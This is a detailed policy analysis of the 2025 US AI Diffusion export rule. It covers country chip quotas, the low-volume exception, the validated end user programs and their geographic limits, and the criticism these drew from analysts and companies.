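The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined the quota as a "cumulative maximum installed base". BIS planned to measure it by adding up the TPP it had licensed since 2025, although "installed base" normally means the equipment in place at a given time.

The two measures could differ in either direction. A country that had 20,000 H100s at the end of 2024 could have licensed 49,900 more and ended up with about 70,000. If, on the other hand, the Indian company in the example had received only 10,000 of its 25,000 H100s when its license expired, Poland would have had 15,000 fewer chips than BIS had licensed. That would have been more than enough room for the startup and the rest of the bank's order, but the regulation did not provide for returning the unused part of a license to the quota. BIS would quite possibly have returned it anyway, though a buyer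 couldn't have relied on that.

The rule is also unclear about broken chips. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that chips lost to "attrition" would no longer count, but it left this out of the regulation's paragraph on country quotas. It included an equivalent sentence in the regulation for validated companies' quotas, so the omission looks like an oversight. If 5 percent of the chips under a full quota had failed, excluding them would have made room for about 2,500 more H100s. BIS also set out no procedure for owners to report failed chips, so it is hard to see how it would have kept the count up to date.

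BIS contradicted itself more plainly on the period the cap covers. The 790 million TPP is almost certainly the total through 2027, because the regulation is the binding text and it counts licenses "cumulatively beginning in 2025". BIS also wrote in its explanation that the allocation was for the entire period through 2027. But in another sentence of the explanation, it planned to total the TPP licensed to each destination "in a given calendar year". Read alone, that suggests a new 790 million each year, or 2.37 billion over three years, enough for about 150,000 H100s. BIS may have meant only that it would add each year's licenses to a running total.

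On January 15, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on its website that it would count exports from January 1, but by February 10 it had changed the starting date to January 13, the day the rule took effect. The twelve-day difference probably affected few chips.

The four months before companies had to comply mattered more. In March 2025 an exporter could still have sent 40,000 H100s to a Polish buyer without a license. According to its website, BIS would count "exports and reexports" from January 13, which seems to include that shipment. Under the regulation, however, it would count only licensed chips, which would exclude the shipment. Stockpiling before May 15 would therefore probably not have used up any of Poland's quota. Buyers in the Emirates could not stockpile this way because they already needed licenses.

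BIS set no allocation for 2028 or later, and wrote that its licensing policies would continue unless it changed the regulations. If its annual reviews had led to no change, most likely the 790 million cap would have stayed in place and countries that had used it up would have remained under a policy of denial. A buyer deciding in 2026 whether to wait could not have assumed that a new quota would open in January 2028.

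### Doubling the quota

In return for government assurances, BIS could have doubled a country's quota to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 99,800 H100s. Perkins Coie presents the increase as a full doubling, but BIS wrote "up to 100%", so it could have granted less. The list of qualifying countries, in paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5, has no column for the size of each increase.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted governments to commit to protecting the chips, but did not say whether they would have to inspect data centers, tighten their own reexport controls or share customs records.

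An increase in the cap would have gone to companies that BIS had not vetted, since validated companies had their own allocations. In effect, BIS would have accepted a government's promise in place of security commitments from each buyer. This makes sense if the main danger is smuggling, because a customs service can stop a shipment that a dishonest buyer would never report. The promise helps less against theft from inside a data center, where security depends on how the owner runs it.

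Paragraph (b) listed no countries when the rule came out, and it was still empty on July 28, 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations for importers and exporters. BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement more than two months earlier, so a larger quota would not have benefited any government. BIS very probably added no countries after that.

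The Emirates would have been a strong candidate. They had already signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States, according to CSIS, and the two governments agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025. BIS cited that framework when it gave the country better terms in July 2026, but it approved buyers by name and set no national quota. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that a company applies by requesting an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to consider the request, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. This approval process is closer to the 2025 rule's validated status than to its quotas.

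### The public dashboard

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised to publish running totals so buyers would know how much of each quota was left. Its website had a "Country Allocation Dashboard", a downloadable table of each country's allocation and the total processing performance (TPP) licensed to date. BIS updated the page at least once, on February 10, 2025.

It is unclear whether the dashboard ever recorded any use. Exporters to Poland or India never had to apply for licenses, because BIS decided before the compliance date not to enforce the rule. Any entries would most likely have been for the Gulf states and other countries where AI chips already needed licenses.

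Even a working dashboard would have shown only licensed TPP, not pending applications, so a company that saw room for 10,000 H100s could not have known whether others had already applied for 20,000.

### The same quota for India and Iceland

India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same quota as Iceland, with about 400,000. The quota allowed one H100 for roughly every 29,000 Indians and one for every eight Icelanders. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s cost roughly $1.25 billion, around 4 percent of Iceland's annual output and a tiny fraction of India's.

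BIS did not explain how it arrived at the country cap of 790 million TPP. For the national validated end user quotas, by contrast, it described an analysis of the clusters needed to train the largest models. The country cap looks like 50,000 H100s multiplied by a rounded 15,800 TPP each.

BIS gave two reasons for the "uniform default country allocations". They would limit the risk of diversion and encourage companies to apply for validated status. As defaults, the quotas were not meant to limit a country's total chips. In India, for example, several validated companies could operate at once, each with its own allocation, and American cloud companies could build there too. India's quota capped only the licensed chips that went to companies BIS had not vetted.

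BIS also avoided much argument by setting the same cap for every Tier 2 country. A formula based on population would have favored India over Singapore, and one based on existing data centers would have favored Malaysia over Indonesia. Every government would have had a reason to lobby over the formula, and the resulting caps would have shown publicly how Washington ranked its partners. BIS had already caused resentment by ranking countries with its Tier 1 list.

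A technical argument also supports a uniform cap. A cluster of 50,000 H100s can train the same model in Reykjavik as in Mumbai. If the danger lies in what one cluster can do, a larger population is no reason for a higher cap.

But that argument supports a limit on each buyer or data center better than a limit on each country. If eight Indian companies had each licensed 6,000 H100s, they would have used 48,000 of the country's quota. A ninth company placing the same order would have faced a policy of denial for most of it, although none of the nine had a cluster close to the national cap. In Iceland, one company could have licensed all 49,900. The uniform quota therefore allowed an unvetted cluster as large as the cap in either country, while restricting medium-sized buyers mainly in the country that had many of them.

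The quota had no connection to the risk of smuggling either. CSIS observed that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland had the same quota as Yemen. It understood the caps as a way to reduce the surplus of chips that might eventually reach China, since the United States could not police every buyer. If so, the quota should have been smallest where genuine demand was smallest. A uniform quota instead leaves the most unused room in countries with few data centers. Tier 2 included about 150 countries, so the quotas added up to roughly 7.5 million H100s, mostly in places that had no use for them. Officials could still have refused a suspicious order from a shell company, because a presumption of approval is not a guarantee, but they would have done so through license review rather than the quota.

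The push toward validated status is the better justification, though it would also have worked unevenly. Large buyers in India or Malaysia could have expected the quota to run out, which would have given them good reason to accept inspections and security rules in exchange for a separate allocation. A company in Iceland or Estonia could have relied on the national quota for years and avoided those obligations. Mid-sized buyers would have had the hardest choice, since an Indian firm that wanted 6,000 H100s might have found the vetting too expensive for a project of that size.

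BIS could have reduced these problems while keeping the rule simple, for example by sorting Tier 2 countries into two or three quota sizes or by limiting how much of a country's quota one unvetted company could use. A company limit would not have required ranking countries, and it would have addressed the stated concern about large clusters more directly.

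## The exception for small orders

An exporter could send a Tier 2 buyer up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced AI chips each calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license and without drawing on the country's quota. BIS called this License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP). The name is misleading because the limit applied to the total, so the chips themselves could be the fastest on the market. BIS reasoned that such quantities were "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". On ChinaTalk, Heim said the exception existed because BIS was short of money and wanted to spend its time on the big data centers.

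### Which shipments qualified

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* covered every destination outside Tier 3. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer and could not use the exception for resales or other transfers within a country. The exception excluded buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 3, wherever they wanted the chips delivered.

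CSIS expected buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia to gain from the exception, since they had previously needed a license even for a single chip. But BIS seems to have forgotten to add LPP to § 740.2, which lists the only license exceptions that exporters may use for AI chips going to most countries in Groups D:1 and D:4. The diffusion rule did add the exception for chip manufacturing to that list. Read literally, § 740.2 barred exporters from using LPP for shipments to the Emirates, Kazakhstan or Vietnam.

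This was almost certainly an oversight. The export-filing notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025) lists all countries as allowable for LPP except Macau and those in Country Group D:5. A careful exporter would still have asked BIS before shipping to Dubai.

### The paperwork in order

1. Before using the exception, the exporter obtained a signed certification from the buyer. The buyer agreed not to pass the chips to prohibited users or uses, and certified that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under LPP that year.
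2. Before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, the exporter emailed BIS.
3. Within 30 days of shipping, the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification.
4. Once the buyer had received 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, the buyer itself emailed BIS.

The exporter did not need BIS's approval or have to wait for a reply. For a large shipment, it could have sent the email and shipped the servers later the same day.

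A shipment could include 25 eight-chip H100 servers before a 26th took it over the 3.2 million mark. That mark is very low for newer hardware. CSIS converts the annual limit to about 449 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72. One rack would have required advance notice, and six would have used nearly all of the year's allowance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its explanation of the rule that the buyer would certify that the new order did not take it over the limit. But on the certification form in the regulation, the buyer certifies only that it hasn't reached the limit yet. A university with 1,600 H100s could truthfully have signed for another 1,000, although the shipment would have broken the rule.

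The form also has no field for the number of chips. A supplier could have split an order for 1,600 H100s into eight shipments of 200 without giving advance notice. BIS would have received the certifications afterwards and known that the university had bought chips, but not how many.

### A university with two suppliers

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and a private Brazilian university with no parent organization had bought H100s from an American and a Taiwanese supplier.

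| Delivery | Supplier | H100s | TPP (millions) | Total for the year (millions) | Notice before shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | American | 800 | 12.7 | 12.7 | Yes |
| December 2025 | Taiwanese | 880 | 13.9 | 26.6 | Yes |
| January 2026 | American | 160 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |

The limit applied to the buyer's purchases from all suppliers together. The Taiwanese supplier could not see the October delivery, so it would have relied on the university's certification. After its December purchase, the university could buy only two more eight-chip servers that year. The count reset to zero on January 1, and by the end of that month the university could lawfully have held 1,840 H100s, more than one year's limit.

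A shipment that arrived after the new year could have counted toward either year's limit. If the Taiwanese supplier had shipped the servers on December 29 and they had arrived on January 6, they would have counted toward 2026 under the regulation's definition of cumulative TPP, which adds up what the buyer has received. But the paragraph that sets the limit refers to exports made in a calendar year, which suggests 2025.

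By buying the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027, the university could have acquired about 5,100 H100s, roughly a tenth of Brazil's national quota, and put them all in one cluster. It could have done this in little more than a year by using one allowance at the end of December 2025, another during 2026 and a third in the first days of January 2027. BIS could have prevented this shortened schedule by applying the limit to any twelve-month period instead of each calendar year.

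Chips that the university received under an ordinary license probably would not have reduced its allowance. The definition of cumulative TPP seems to count them, but the limit and the certification cover only shipments under LPP. A buyer could therefore have received 5,000 H100s under a license and 1,700 more under the exception in the same year.

### Adding up purchases under one parent

In its explanation of the rule, BIS defined the buyer (the ultimate consignee) as the entity that owns the chips, but in the regulation it used "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" over them.

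Take an Indian conglomerate with a bank, a steelmaker and a software company, each buying its own servers. Under the explanation, each subsidiary could have received 1,700 H100s a year, or 5,100 between them. Under the regulation, the three would have shared a single allowance of 1,700. The regulation is the binding text, and its version is also more sensible, since a company could otherwise have raised its limit by setting up more subsidiaries. (The export-filing notice uses a third wording, a limit "per end user", but a filing notice could not have changed the regulation.)

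The stricter definition made more work for large groups. The parent would have had to sign the certification and track purchases by subsidiaries in several countries, including ones that had never dealt with American export controls.

The exception also works poorly for public institutions. The regulation does not specify whether a government can be an ultimate parent. If it can, Brazil's dozens of federal universities would all have shared 1,700 H100s a year. BIS can hardly have intended this, because the White House named universities first among the buyers the exception was meant for.

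### Chips that one company owned and another ran

A company based in a Tier 1 country could count its purchases against the allowance of another entity that would operate the chips. Suppose a French leasing company had bought 600 H100s for a bank in Kenya to run and 1,500 for a telephone company in Chile. The total of 2,100 would have exceeded the French company's own limit. By counting the chips against its customers' allowances, it could have supplied both and kept its own allowance for other purchases.

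BIS did not mention this clause in its explanation. Its likely purpose was to let allied leasing and hosting companies serve many small customers without reaching the limit after one or two. The clause did not cover a leasing company from Abu Dhabi, which could have supplied only 1,700 H100s a year to all its customers combined. It would not have helped an ordinary cloud company either, because cloud companies usually operate the chips they rent out.

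The regulation did not require the operator to agree to having the chips counted against its allowance, or even to know about it. The Chilean company could later have ordered 500 H100s of its own and certified in good faith that it had not yet received any, even though the French company had already used most of the Chilean company's allowance.

### How many real orders were this small

The White House said the "overwhelming majority of chip orders" fell under the limit, but it gave no figures or source and did not specify whether it meant orders worldwide or only those from Tier 2 countries. Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales* says the exemption mainly covers small purchases by universities, research institutions and medical organizations, but this closely follows the White House's wording and adds no evidence.

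Independent analysts had little data to check the claim against. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said on ChinaTalk that only chip suppliers and server makers could see what share of AI chips was going to Tier 2 countries. Heim said on the same program that data was needed on how many chips were flowing around the world.

The closest official figure for the number of small orders is in the rule's paperwork estimate. BIS expected the whole rule to add 800 submissions, but didn't specify a period or a breakdown. Every exporter using LPP had to send BIS at least one document. Even if none of the 800 submissions were license applications, they would average about five for each of the roughly 150 Tier 2 countries. Either BIS expected very few orders of any size, or it left small orders out of the estimate.

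The White House's claim is still quite plausible. Anthropic, an American AI developer, put the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, and few universities or hospitals spend that much on computers in a year. But even if most orders are small, they may account for less than half of the computing power. If 99 buyers order 100 chips each and one orders 20,000, 99 percent of the orders are small, but the large one contains two thirds of the chips.

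The White House also called the exception an improvement over the status quo. That was true in the Gulf, assuming exporters could use LPP there, but a Brazilian or Polish university could previously buy the same chips with no certification or notice.

### Small buyers and their distributors

BIS wrote in its explanation that LPP was "not available for exports or reexports made through distributors". This restriction was awkward for the buyers BIS had in mind, because a hospital that wants two AI servers will often buy them from a local reseller, which imports, installs and repairs them. A reseller in São Paulo could not have imported servers under LPP to sell to local customers, and the ban on transfers within Brazil would have blocked the sale to the hospital anyway. The reseller would have needed licenses, and the chips would have counted toward Brazil's quota. An order for 16 H100s could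 therefore have involved more paperwork than an order for 1,600 from a university large enough to buy directly from the manufacturer.

The argument for the ban is that a limit on each buyer only works if the exporter knows who the buyer is. A distributor with a large stock of H100s may not know its customers yet, and it is an obvious source for smugglers.

The ban was also narrower than it sounds. The regulation does not mention distributors. It requires the exporter to ship "directly" to the buyer but allows shipments through intermediate consignees, a term that normally means agents such as freight forwarders. A Brazilian reseller could probably have taken the hospital's order and had the manufacturer ship the servers straight to the hospital, as long as the hospital became the owner and signed the certification. A distributor in Miami selling to the hospital would itself have been the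 exporter, so it would arguably have met the requirement too. Local resellers would still have lost the ability to keep servers in stock, which matters most to a customer who needs a replacement quickly.

Tom's Hardware raised a related question about gaming cards, which distributors buy in bulk. Those cards had their own exception with no quantity limit, so the ban would have had little effect on them.

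### Many small orders

The objection about smuggling is more serious. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) called LPP "The Loophole" in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Defenders had argued that the rule was not too onerous because most shipments fell under the limit. Patel and colleagues replied that this "cuts both ways", since many smugglers may also deal in small quantities and could carry on as before.

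BIS set no limit on how many buyers in one country could use the exception. Thirty companies with separate owners could together have imported about 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the country's whole quota through 2027. If the thirty were shell companies working for the same Chinese buyer, their purchases should have counted together and would not have qualified anyway, but shell companies can hide that connection.

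Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supported the rule as a whole but urged BIS to reduce the limit, because a $40 million order could go ahead without review. Anthropic accepted that the exception served legitimate commercial purposes. It proposed no figure and wanted the four departments that vet data centers to set the new limit. The lobby group TechNet, by contrast, wanted more flexibility on small purchases.

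The main reply to the smuggling objection is that LPP still required more than the old rules in most of the world. A Malaysian company that previously didn't need to tell BIS anything would have had to sign a statement, and investigators could have used a false statement against it. Patel and colleagues acknowledged this paper trail but doubted it would be enough. They pointed to the network of shell companies Huawei had used to obtain chips and chipmaking tools, and expected the US government to be "caught flat footed" again.

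The paper trail would probably have been hard to follow because the certifications BIS designed did not include quantities or addresses. BIS could have asked for the number of chips, the site and the buyer's owner on every form, which would have taken an honest university a few minutes. A lower limit would have made smugglers set up more companies, but it would also have required more honest buyers to apply for licenses.

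After BIS announced that it would replace the rule, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed removing exceptions for low volumes as a possible change. It also listed new controls aimed at Southeast Asia and other centers of smuggling.

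## Universal validated end users and the limits on where they could build

An American cloud company that wanted data centers in India, Poland and Brazil could have applied for ordinary licenses and competed with local buyers for chips under three national quotas. Alternatively, a single universal validated-end-user (UVEU) authorization would have covered every country outside Tier 3, and the company's chips would not have counted toward any country's quota. In exchange, the company would have had to meet security conditions, keep most of its computing power in Tier 1 and train its largest models there.

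### Who applied, and how

The owner of the chips had to apply, and it qualified if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a Tier 1 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would decide complete applications within 30 days, "as appropriate", which allowed it to take longer. Patel and colleagues expected a streamlined process for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, but warned that coordinating the four reviewing departments might slow it down.

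The terms for universal validated end users were lighter than those of the October 2024 data-center program. BIS no longer asked these applicants for a list of their customers. It also could not add conditions beyond the published ones when it granted the status.

The rule is awkward for data centers where one company owns the chips and another runs them. Suppose an American company owned 10,000 H100s in Johor and a Malaysian company operated the servers. Under the regulation, the operator needed its own universal authorization, which a Malaysian-owned company could not get. BIS's explanation mentions only "a VEU authorization", so a national one would have been enough. The regulation prevails over the explanation, so the American owner would probably have had to run the servers itself or hire an operator based in an allied country. It was easier to use a Malaysian landlord that supplied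 only the building and the guards. The owner had to name the landlord in its application and include the landlord's signed certification for any requirement the owner could not vouch for.

### Notice before building or moving chips

An approved company had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new data center. For example, if it wanted servers to arrive at a new site in Kenya on July 1, 2026, it had to send BIS the address by January 2. BIS would then add the site to its public list, under a corporate address if the company preferred. If the list was out of date when the servers were ready, the company could show its suppliers the authorization letter.

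A second notice period, of 60 days, applied when a company planned to move chips between countries under the authorization, for example from a site in Poland to the new one in Kenya, or to build or install data centers in a country it had not mentioned to BIS before. BIS could require a license for such a move or set extra conditions for entering the country. A company could therefore build without further licenses only if BIS did not object to the plan.

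Lennart Heim noted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that one approval would still have replaced a license for every shipment to the Gulf. The half-year wait was new in Poland or Malaysia. It would have mattered little to a company building a data center from scratch, which usually takes longer than six months, but more to one renting space in a finished building.

Relying on one approval was also risky. If a company broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide. BIS could also stop the company from operating in a country whose government had ended a security arrangement with the United States, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

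### The 25, 7 and 50 percent limits

BIS limited where a company with universal status could put its computing power:

- at most 25 percent of the total outside Tier 1;
- at most 7 percent in any one country outside Tier 1;
- for companies headquartered in the United States, at most 50 percent outside the United States.

The total was the combined TPP of all chips that exceeded the 3A090.a thresholds and that the company, its subsidiaries and its parents owned anywhere in the world. It included chips that the company had designed for itself but not chips that it rented from another owner. BIS gave no reason for choosing these percentages.

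An American company with chips totaling one million H100-equivalents had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 outside Tier 1, and at most 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country. For example, it could have put 70,000 each in India, Brazil and Malaysia, leaving 40,000 for the rest of Tier 2, or 10,000 in each of 25 countries. If it placed the full 250,000 outside Tier 1, it could place at most another 250,000 in the eighteen allied countries. A French company of the same size had no minimum for France or the United States, so it could have placed its other 750,000 anywhere in Tier 1.

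BIS would have measured the American share on two reporting dates, February 1 and August 1. The regulation sets no measuring date for the other two limits and provides only that a company may not "transfer or install" more than the stated share. If a company retired old servers in Texas, its share in Malaysia could have risen above 7 percent even though it had added no chips there. As worded, the limit would not have required the company to remove chips from Malaysia, but the company could not have added more there until its total computing power grew.

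The wording also left a gap in the 50 percent US minimum, which applied only to "U.S.-headquartered entities with UVEU status". An American company's Irish subsidiary has its headquarters in Tier 1 and could have applied in its own name. The other two limits would still have counted the whole group's chips, but on a literal reading the US minimum would not have applied. BIS probably would not have accepted this if it had noticed.

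### What the limits allowed at different sizes

Because the limits were percentages, a company's allowance abroad grew with its fleet. The table shows this for American companies, in H100-equivalents.

| Total fleet | Minimum in the United States | Maximum outside Tier 1 | Maximum in one Tier 2 country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,300 | 12,150 | 6,075 | About 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
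| 713,000 | 356,500 | 178,250 | About 49,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 750,000 | 210,000 |

A company needed about 713,000 H100-equivalents before the 7 percent it could place in one Tier 2 country matched that country's quota (790 million TPP divided by 0.07 is 11.3 billion TPP). With three million, it could have placed more than four times the quota in one country. A company with fewer than about 24,300 could place less in a Tier 2 country than an ordinary buyer there could import in a single year under the small-order exception.

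A company at its limit in Malaysia could add chips there only if it also expanded elsewhere. To install 7,000 more H100s in Malaysia, it had to enlarge its worldwide fleet by 100,000, which meant finding space for the other 93,000 in other countries. The largest cloud companies were already expanding on that scale, but few of their smaller competitors could have done so.

Smaller companies had alternatives, since the percentage limits applied only to companies that took universal status. An American company with 100,000 H100s could have sought ordinary licenses for India and received far more than the 7,000 chips allowed by the 7 percent limit, as long as India's quota lasted. It could also have applied for a national authorization, whose allowance did not depend on fleet size. That allowance was to reach about 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, which is more than 7 percent of any fleet smaller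 than about 4.6 million. The large companies' advantage therefore came more from speed and convenience than from the number of chips, because they could plan for dozens of countries under one approval, while a smaller competitor had to accept a low limit or apply country by country.

The fixed cost of qualifying also favored the largest cloud companies. Jimmy Goodrich said on ChinaTalk that they already had the lawyers, staff and government security certifications. Heim similarly judged that leading cloud providers got a simplified way to build around the world, while everyone else had a harder time.

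### Oracle's case against percentages

Oracle, an American software and cloud company, made the most detailed attack on the limits. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the company, called them the "50/25/7 percent" rule in *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025). He objected that the amount a company could export depended on unrelated things it did at home. For example, a company that installed more chips in the United States to run video games or business software could send more chips to Malaysia. He argued that a given number of chips in a country is either a problem or not, regardless of how many the company has installed in the United States.

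This is a good objection if the danger is what one cluster can do, because 70,000 H100s in Malaysia are equally capable whether or not their owner has another 930,000 elsewhere. But BIS had another aim. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials wanted American cloud companies to act as gatekeepers for AI in Tier 2 countries without moving American computing power offshore to countries that were neither democracies nor allies. A percentage suits that purpose better than a fixed number, which would soon be out of date because the industry is growing so fast.

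Glueck's other calculation is less convincing. He divided 25 by 7 to get about 3.6, and concluded that the limits effectively shrank Tier 2 from 143 countries to three and a half. That is true only for a company that builds up to its maximum in every country it enters. Each company also had its own allowance, so three companies with a million H100-equivalents each could together have installed 210,000 in Malaysia. Glueck also warned that allied countries would have to compete for whatever a company had left after filling its Tier 2 allowance, but this could have happened only if the company wanted half of its computing power abroad.

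Patel and colleagues had the best evidence on how many companies were in that position, because they track individual data centers. They expected all the major American cloud companies to keep well over half of their computing power in the United States for the next few years, and to stay safely above 75 percent in Tier 1. They identified two companies with a problem: Microsoft, whose planned investments in Malaysia would take it "right up against the line", and Oracle, which was "way over the limitations".

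If that is right, Oracle had a stronger commercial reason to object than its larger rivals. The limits also counted chips installed before 2025. A company with 200,000 H100s, 60,000 of them in Tier 2, would have been at 30 percent. To reach 25 percent without removing any, it would have needed another 40,000 in Tier 1. Heim thought it hard to tell whether companies were complaining about real financial harm or using the change of administration to try to defeat the rule. Oracle's interest makes its forecasts of disaster for the whole industry less persuasive, though it doesn't invalidate its argument about percentages.

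### Whether the largest companies wrote the rule for themselves

Patel and colleagues went further and called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Even before the final text came out, Oracle had rejected the idea that the rule helped companies like it. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), a response to a leaked draft, complained that the status "shackles" cloud companies to BIS "in perpetuity". Glueck wrote that the rule's government supporters claimed to be protecting American cloud companies from global competition, and replied that the industry needed no such help.

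Regulatory capture usually means that companies shaped a regulation for their own benefit. The fleet data support the claim that the companies benefit, but they are not evidence of influence, and Microsoft publicly opposed a central part of the rule. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, asked why Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not support a rule that could eliminate many of their competitors. Goodrich answered that industries rarely welcome oversight of most of their business, and compared them to the carmakers that at first resisted seatbelts.

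Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, asked the new administration to keep the security standards and remove the numerical caps. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion that year on AI infrastructure, more than half of it in the United States, and expected a "solid majority" of its computing power to stay there, so the 50 percent limit would hardly have restricted it. Microsoft complained that customers in Tier 2 countries had begun to doubt that they could buy enough computing power from it in future, and might turn to Chinese suppliers.

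Microsoft's example was a $700 million expansion in Poland, less than 1 percent of its planned spending for the year. Spending is a poor measure of computing power, but the figure suggests that Microsoft was far below the 7 percent limit there. Its argument about Poland concerned confidence more than a lack of room under the limit. The post lists nine Tier 2 countries as American friends but leaves out Malaysia, where Patel and colleagues say the limit would have affected Microsoft most.

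Nvidia opposed the rule as a whole. It praised the government for having previously left the design, marketing and sale of mainstream computers to industry. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* reports that Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, accused the administration of trying to "rig" the market. A chip maker has little to gain from a rule that steers sales toward its largest customers, some of which also design their own chips. Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk that Nvidia would lose sales because the West did not have enough data centers for all the chips that could no longer go elsewhere.

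### Training in Tier 1, serving users anywhere

The geographic limits would not by themselves have kept the training of large models in allied countries. A cluster of 70,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, performs 10^26 operations in about six weeks. BIS therefore also barred companies with validated status from training a model above the control threshold, "in whole or in part", at any site outside Tier 1 without its permission. An American developer would have needed that permission to split a large training run between Texas and Mumbai, even if most of the work took place in Texas.

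The company could still adapt a finished model abroad, as long as this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. If it had trained a model in Texas with 4 × 10^26 operations, it could have used up to 10^26 more in Mumbai to fine-tune the model for Indian languages.

The ban also covered renting chips to outsiders for such training, wherever the chips were located. As worded, it would have stopped an American cloud company with universal status from letting an Indian developer train a model above the threshold in Virginia. BIS only warned competitors without the status to ask whether the customer meant to take the finished model abroad. A company that wanted easier terms in Tier 2 therefore had to give up some business at home, though in January 2025 few developers outside Tier 1 could have afforded a training run of that size.

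Users everywhere could still run finished models, which is known as inference. A company could let foreign customers query its models over the internet or rent them chips to run their own models. BIS wrote that it would prohibit this abroad only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States. The reasoning was that someone who queries a model never receives its weights, so they can't copy it or easily remove its safeguards.

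Serving those users well can require a site near them. Heim mentioned faster responses and local data rules as reasons to run ChatGPT in many countries. A company with universal status could have trained a model in Texas, copied the weights to its own data center in Mumbai and served Indian customers from there, if the site met the security conditions.

Training and inference can be hard to tell apart from outside. Patel and colleagues thought cloud companies would have to track what customers did on clusters of more than about 10,000 chips, which would make truly confidential computing "effectively illegal". They also argued that a provider should already know any customer large enough to train a model above the threshold. The provider probably does know who the customer is, but if it rents out bare servers, it may not know what is running on them.

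Patel and colleagues also noted that the rule did not address inference-time scaling, in which a model gives better answers by doing more computing on each question. The more developers rely on this, the less a ban on training abroad limits what a foreign cluster can do. Chinese companies such as ByteDance could also keep renting chips from American clouds for inference. Patel and colleagues believed this was deliberate, because companies that depend on American clouds are easy to cut off.

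### Applications before May 2025

It is not clear whether any company applied for or received universal status before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. The BIS FAQ explained how to apply but named no applicants or approved companies. BIS planned to list approved companies in the regulations, but an authorization letter was valid even before the list was updated, so a company missing from the list could still have been approved.

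A company that applied for universal validated end user status in January could have had a decision well before May. But most companies did not need the status until the compliance date, and many hoped the new administration would change the rule before then. Companies with projects in the Emirates or Saudi Arabia had the most to gain from applying early, because they already needed licenses.

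## National validated end users and their rising quotas

A data-center company based in India or the Emirates could apply to become a national validated end user (NVEU), but not a universal one. NVEU authorization covered a single country. Its quota, which was separate from the national one, rose from 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

### Who could apply, and what they had to disclose

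Companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply, including those from Tier 1, which some summaries omit. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) describes national status as one for companies headquartered in Tier 2, and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* also links it to Tier 2 entities. A small American cloud company could have sought a national authorization for India and received the same allowance as an Indian competitor. An American company that already had universal status would have gained little, because its limit of 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country covered all the chips its group owned.

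The eligibility clause appears looser than BIS intended. A company qualifies if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in an eligible country, or if the company is merely "located" in one. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia would have met that test, though a separate security condition on foreign ownership and influence would have excluded it.

A company that wanted data centers in Poland, Kenya and Brazil needed three authorizations. Unlike universal applications, these had no 30-day target, and BIS could add requirements based on the country's risks.

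The owner of the chips had to apply. If several companies would own and operate a site, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted a joint application, but the regulation also required a separate operator to have "its own" national authorization. The simplest reading is that one application would lead to two approvals, but this doesn't settle whose quota the chips would count toward. If an Emirati fund owned 50,000 H100s and an Indian company ran them, the chips probably counted toward the fund's quota, since BIS counted universal validated end users' chips by owner. The Indian company would then have had its own unused quota in the Emirates.

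Applicants had to list the data center's current and potential customers unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented it. After approval, they had to send BIS an inventory of their chips, the dates they received them, and a list of current customers every January and July. A second report, on the chips at each facility, was due about two weeks later. Companies with universal status filed similar reports but did not have to name their customers, which gave them an advantage with clients who valued secrecy. The customer lists would have helped officials spot front companies, though BIS did not ask how much computing power each customer used.

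### Showing that the chips were still in the country

National applicants also had to describe how they could verify that their chips had not left the authorized country. BIS gave the example of measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers".

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another, which replies at once. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the other computer is at most 200 kilometers away. For example, a trusted server in Dubai could ping a data center in Abu Dhabi. A machine in Shenzhen, about 5,900 kilometers from Dubai, would need at least 59 milliseconds to reply. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the machine is nearby. A slow reply doesn't prove that it has moved, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also delay replies from a nearby machine.

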